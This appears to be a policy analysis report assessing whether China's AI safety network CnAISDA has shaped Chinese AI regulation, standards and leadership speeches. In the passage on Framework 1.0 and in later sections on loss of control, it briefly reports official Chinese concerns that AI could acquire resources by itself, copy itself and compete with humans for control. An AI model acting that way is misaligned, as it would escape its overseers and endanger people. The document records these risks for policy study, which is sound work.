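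Ambiguity about who answers to whom does more harm when the network tests models or collects companies' promises than when it hosts discussions, because someone must act on the test results and be able to establish whether companies kept their promises. The ambiguity did limited damage while CnAISDA's main work was representing China abroad. It became more serious in July 2025, when CnAISDA's members put their names to commitments that were mainly for companies to carry out.

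The members could end much of the uncertainty without becoming a government agency by publishing a short charter that names a director, a supervising department and a person responsible for following up on the commitments. The scholars could still speak for themselves at conferences. But the supervising department would be less able to keep its distance from the association, because foreign institutes and Chinese developers would know where to send their complaints.

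## Influence on Chinese AI policy

Nobody has identified a government department that receives CnAISDA's advice, so the network has no known formal way to change Chinese policy. Its founders and members have several informal ways, most of which predate it. Showing that CnAISDA itself has influence therefore requires evidence that Chinese policy since February 2025 would have been different without it.

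### Routes to the policymakers

The people behind CnAISDA can reach officials through advisory posts. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese academics often bring technical knowledge and foreign ideas into government, and that many advise senior leaders. Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology committee that issued the 2021 ethical norms on keeping AI under human control. Zeng Yi sits on the same committee. Fu Ying led work on AI principles in 2019 that also called for AI to be safe and controllable. Xi praised Andrew Yao's scientific work in a public letter in 2024, which probably makes officials more willing to listen to him.

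All of this came before the launch in Paris. Singer and colleagues expected the network to matter mainly by giving these people and their institutions more political weight, rather than through its own actions. That is plausible but hard to check. If Xue persuades an official in a private meeting, an outsider cannot tell whether being a founder of CnAISDA helped, because Xue was already a long-standing adviser.

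Members can also help draft technical standards. This work is better documented, because Chinese standards documents usually list the organisations that wrote them. In January 2026 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which is not part of CnAISDA, published a draft guide to the safe use of AI for comment. Its foreword lists 22 drafting organisations, including the Shanghai AI Innovation Center (the legal entity behind Shanghai AI Laboratory), the national computer emergency response centre, a technical centre under the CAC, two state-owned banks and six technology companies, including Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business. CnAISDA is not named, but the list ends with "etc.", so other CnAISDA members may have helped.

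CnAISDA's members are a small minority of the organisations working on national AI safety standards. TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended. Even if all eight CnAISDA members attended, they made up less than 4 percent of the organisations.

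The founders' standing abroad may give them another way to influence policy. Officials negotiating about AI with foreign governments need people who know how foreign experts think, and Tsinghua has many of them. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a collection of Chinese views from the time of President Trump's visit in May 2026, includes the views of Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua. She argued that talk of an "AI race" weakens incentives for safety, and warned that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Concordia AI says such views are not government policy but help shape the debate in China.

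Foreigners invite the Tsinghua scholars because they seem close to the government, and the government may value them because of these invitations. Their reputation for influence could therefore last for years even if they changed no policy.

### Who wrote the policies

The table lists the main steps Chinese authorities have taken on AI safety since CnAISDA's launch, along with the first safety framework, from 2024. It shows where CnAISDA, one of its members or one of its experts had a documented role.

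| Date | Step | Responsible body | Documented part for the network, a member or an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | None known; before the launch |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Party leadership | None known |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the computer emergency response centre, guided by the CAC | Unnamed laboratories and universities helped; a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher explained it afterwards |
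| January 2026 | Draft guide to the safe use of AI | TC260 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, through its legal entity |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC and other departments | None known |
| In preparation, 2026 | Mandatory standard on agent safety | No published list of drafters | None known |
| July 2026 | Safety benchmark for large models | A research centre under the MIIT | None known |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | Party leadership | None known |
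| September 2026 | Article by the minister of state security | The minister | None known |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) appeared on 9 September 2024, five months before CnAISDA's launch in Paris. According to The Straits Times, it listed the risk that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. It also mentioned the danger that AI could help people get knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The most dramatic fears in official Chinese documents therefore predate CnAISDA and can't be credited to it, though its future founders may have contributed to the framework as individuals.

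In August 2024, Sheehan observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Beijing was already giving AI safety a higher priority, although the subject remained tied to technological progress and rivalry between states.

### The Politburo session

The Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the party, held its second study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

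Singer and colleagues relied heavily on this session when they suggested that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. The timing fits, because the session took place about ten weeks after the Paris launch, where the network had asked in a document for early warning about catastrophic AI systems. They also cited a March statement by the Chinese ambassador in Washington that AI could open "Pandora's box".

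The case for the network's influence looks weaker given several other facts. The lecturer at the session was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Nobody has published the names of the officials who wrote the summary. Chinese planners also use its vocabulary of monitoring, warning and emergency response when they write about floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. In the newsletter issue that reported the network's launch, Concordia AI noted that high-level plans for public safety and emergencies already referred to AI safety. It also reported that one of China's seven most senior officials had warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum's January meeting in Davos.

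Other bodies then did the practical work. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The guidelines cover the "emergency response" part of the Politburo's list but do not explicitly deal with frontier risks. Concordia AI also describes a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that added a clause on AI, which created no new obligations for developers and served mainly as a signal.

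### The second framework

Framework 2.0 is the most important of the technical documents because it shows how Chinese authorities turn a concern into rules. Sheehan and Singer write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that TC260 and the computer emergency response centre published it under the CAC's guidance. According to the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the emergency response centre organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write it together.

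The drafters went further than in 2024 in several ways:

- **Weapons.** They discussed nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge in more detail and proposed removing sensitive material of this kind from training data.
- **Loss of control.** They added a principle of preventing it, and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.
- **Open models.** They warned that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals could adapt such models.
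- **Work.** They expected demand for traditional labour to fall significantly.
- **Grading.** They introduced a scheme that ranks risks by a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use.

Several of these changes would please CnAISDA's founders, and some of its members probably contributed to the framework. Sheehan and Singer found influential technical bodies close to the government, leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei in the framework's acknowledgements. These categories very likely include at least one of the network's eight members. But Sheehan and Singer's article on who was behind the framework does not mention CnAISDA. Singer had co-written the Carnegie study of the network four months earlier, so he would probably have mentioned it if he had thought it played a part.

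Afterwards Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website in which he called the new version of the framework a "major leap" (Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Wang thought that the aim had moved from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which does not belong to CnAISDA, wrote a similar commentary. The CAC evidently trusts Wang to explain its thinking, but this does not show that he helped to form it.

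The network's Paris document is a better test of the network's influence because it contained some ideas of its own, such as warning thresholds for catastrophic systems. If those ideas had shaped Framework 2.0, one would expect to see them in its grading scheme. But a popular chatbot could rank high on that scheme because many people use it, even if it has no dangerous ability, whereas a warning threshold of the kind discussed in Paris would depend on what the model can do.

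The framework is not binding, but it has consequences. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Its drafters had also warned that people may become emotionally dependent on AI products that imitate human company, and by July 2026 interim rules for such services were in force in China. This does not prove that the rules came from the framework, but in both cases the CAC and the committee under it were in charge.

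Sheehan and Singer also highlight the framework's call for an "AI safety assessment system". A national safety institute would be an obvious choice to run one, but nobody has publicly given CnAISDA the job.

### Agents and the new benchmark

In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must become better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software weaknesses.

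The regulator's guidelines on AI agents do not appear to come from CnAISDA. The network's session at WAIC in July 2025 included discussion of the systemic risks of agents, and according to AI Frontiers many people in the audience were probably hearing such ideas for the first time. But the safety commitments that CAICT and other members published at that session dropped earlier wording about uncontrollable elements in agents, and the regulator went further on this subject than the network's own text. CAICT's convention for agents, like the guidelines, promises users the final decision on important matters, but it came six months later. If one borrowed from the other on this point, CAICT borrowed from the regulator.

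A mandatory standard on agent safety would bind companies, unlike guidelines. Its list of drafters would be worth checking for CnAISDA, whose inclusion would be new. CAICT's inclusion would be unsurprising, given its work on agents.

The safety benchmark announced in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with the view that the network is influential. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the MIIT-led National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre was recruiting companies and experts to build it. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight to score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

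CAICT, which answers to the same ministry, already had a safety benchmark, as did Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua, but the research centre said that current frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance. The ministry had two institutes inside CnAISDA but let a third, outside the network, build a new test. CnAISDA's members could still answer the open call, but officials who regarded CnAISDA as China's safety institute would probably have turned to it first.

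Rivalry inside the ministry may explain the choice better than any judgement about CnAISDA does. The research centre had also helped to draft TC260's guide in January, so it was working on AI safety and may have wanted a test of its own. Whatever the reason, being part of the network did not get the members the job.

### Speeches and signed articles

Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he promised better laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to monitor its intrinsic and derivative risks.

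Both expressions can be traced to earlier documents. Framework 2.0 sorts risks into inherent, application and derivative ones, so the speechwriters were probably using the CAC's categories. The wording on human control is close to that of the 2021 ethical norms, which came from the committee that Xue Lan chaired. This is the best evidence that one of CnAISDA's founders has influenced what the leadership says, but it is modest, because many officials and scholars have used the phrase since, and Xue did this work about four years before the network existed.

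Xi also reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Trivium China had noticed growing speculation that regulators might stop the release of open models for safety reasons, and took the speech as an answer to it. An observer looking for influence could have found it whichever position Xi took. The observer could credit his support for open models to Fu Ying, who had defended them the day after the Paris launch, and could have credited a restriction to the Paris document's call to curb the spread of dangerous models.

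On the day of the speech, the NDRC and other departments released an action plan for international cooperation on AI. Singer and colleagues suspected that the commission was the network's patron. Safety governance is one of the plan's eight headings, according to a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial control systems. The digest does not name an organisation to do the work. CnAISDA held its closed-door dialogue in the same city the next day.

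The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his article in a magazine run by the CAC. According to China Daily, he saw risks in fields including political security, espionage, data protection and military affairs. He accused hostile forces of using generative AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which he called a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. He also wrote that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems. CnAISDA's members share this last concern, but the American models he named, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, are a more obvious reason for it than the association's influence.

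Later that month TC260 issued Framework 3.0. The committee has released a new version every September for three years. CnAISDA is not known to have published a policy document of its own since its Paris proposals, apart from the commitments that CAICT led.

### The case for influence and the case against

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the thinking of China's leaders and helping prepare for regulation. They based this on officials' increasingly specific language. They called the group a minority in a policy world that cared mostly about development, and said it was "definitively unanswered" whether the group could turn its standing after Paris into changes in domestic policy.

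They also proposed WAIC in July 2025 as a test of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The premier used his speech there to propose a new international organisation, and the companies' commitments changed only slightly. By October the same three writers judged in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action. They now thought the real test was whether it could help move China from talking about frontier risks to reducing them. The 2026 conference did better on the original test, with Xi himself speaking about human control, but CnAISDA had a smaller public role in it than the year before.

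A more sceptical Geopolitechs commentary in September 2025 said that the government had become cautious after an earlier wave of enthusiasm, and that much of the academic debate had limited influence on policy. It also said that the CAC had slowed its work on binding rules and kept control of the subject through TC260's yearly framework. The record since then mostly supports this. Every technical document in the table came from the CAC, TC260 or a body under the MIIT, and none credits the network.

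But the sceptical account is too strong if it means that scholars do not matter. Laboratories and universities helped to write Framework 2.0, and the CAC asked scholars to explain it. Experts do influence Chinese policy through the CAC's committees, which existed before CnAISDA and do not need it. The main disagreement between the two accounts is therefore smaller than it looks. The same few people could be gaining influence, as Singer and colleagues describe, while the same few agencies keep control, as the Geopolitechs commentator describes, if the agencies take ideas from those people whenever it suits them.

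In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), Matt Sheehan thought official views on AI safety had changed largely because the technology had, but also because groups within China had raised the subject and gained some attention from the leadership. The leaders had put safety on the agenda without deciding what they thought of it.

### Why a shared concern proves little

When officials and CnAISDA's founders worry about the same things, the founders may have persuaded the officials, but there are at least three other possible explanations. Both may be reacting to the same events, such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 or Anthropic's Mythos. Both may be drawing on the same official text, since TC260 and Xue Lan each presented their work as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Or the founders may have adopted the officials' language, perhaps to gain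 official support.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against the growing belief in the West that Chinese views of AI safety are converging with Western ones. An official who calls for *anquan* may be referring to political content, as Chen Yixin does in much of his article.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little agreement is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis as follows:

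Odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the network has influence) / P(evidence if it has none)

A speech by Chinese leaders about human control of AI would be much weaker evidence of CnAISDA's influence than a national standard that named the network as a drafter. Leaders would very probably give such a speech anyway, so its probability might be 90 percent if the network has influence and 80 percent if it has none. The speech would then raise even odds of influence to 1.125, or a probability of about 53 percent. The standard might have a probability of 30 percent with influence and 2 percent without it, which would raise even odds to 15, or a probability of about 94 percent. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similar contrast.

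The same reasoning limits what critics can conclude from the missing credits. With the same invented numbers, a missing credit would lower the probability that the network has influence only from 50 percent to about 42 percent, because even an influential network would often go unnamed. The Chinese leadership does not publish who advises it in private. A long series of documents that never mention the network is stronger evidence than a single omission, but the difference is smaller if the same office keeps deciding whom to name.

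Several kinds of evidence would be much stronger than similar language:

- **Drafting credits.** CnAISDA could appear in the foreword of a standard or the acknowledgements of a framework. A member's name alone would show less, since members already took part in such work on their own account.
- **A distinctive idea.** Regulators could adopt something that appeared first in a CnAISDA document, such as warning thresholds for dangerous abilities. General terms such as "controllable" have too many possible sources.
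- **Citations.** An official text could refer to the network's findings, or to a joint test by its members, as the reason for a rule.
- **A delegated task.** A ministry could ask the network to run the safety assessment system that Framework 2.0 calls for, and pay for it.
- **Testimony.** An official could explain in public what the network had changed. Huo Fupeng's statement of July 2025 confirmed government support but claimed no effect on policy.

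The planned AI law may provide some evidence of CnAISDA's influence. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 on draft laws by Chinese experts. Such drafts usually have named authors, so it will be possible to see whether a founder of CnAISDA wrote one and whether the legislature kept the parts on frontier risks.

### One voice or several

A single institute has a clear channel for influencing policy. When the British institute finds that a model can complete a long cyberattack, its staff can tell their own minister, and officials who write rules know whom to ask about it. The institute is not guaranteed a hearing and has no say over regulation, and the American centre lost even its freedom to publish in 2026. But because the advice comes from a known official body, a minister who ignores it may later have to explain why.

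CnAISDA's members speak to different parts of the state. CAICT and CCID report to the MIIT, Xue Lan can speak to the State Council, and Shanghai AI Laboratory takes part in TC260's work under the CAC. This is an advantage because several bodies share authority over AI in China. The CAC might ignore an institute inside the MIIT, but eight institutions with different superiors are unlikely to be shut out everywhere. Ideas that several of them repeat could seem like a consensus to an official who does not know they belong to the same network.

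To influence policy together, the network's institutions would need to give the same advice, and they do not always do so. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety study by a major state-affiliated think tank, which appears to be CAICT because the same think tank had tested coding models. The study accepts that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, but gives the risk a medium-to-low priority because it rates it as unlikely in the near term. An MIIT official who wants to do little can cite CAICT, while one who is worried can cite Andrew Yao, a founder of the same network, who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity.

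A single institute usually has to settle disagreements among its experts before it advises a minister. It may settle them wrongly, whereas a network lets officials see that experts differ. But CnAISDA has no published procedure for weighing its members' views, and no duty to produce a joint assessment, which would require them to try.

CnAISDA's lack of a task also affects foreign policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that an agreement between leaders creates a channel but no working process unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. Chinese leaders who wanted thresholds for dangerous models could ask CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory or TC260 to write them. They could also ask CnAISDA, but its members would first have to decide which of them would do the work, and the CAC would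 not have to accept the result.
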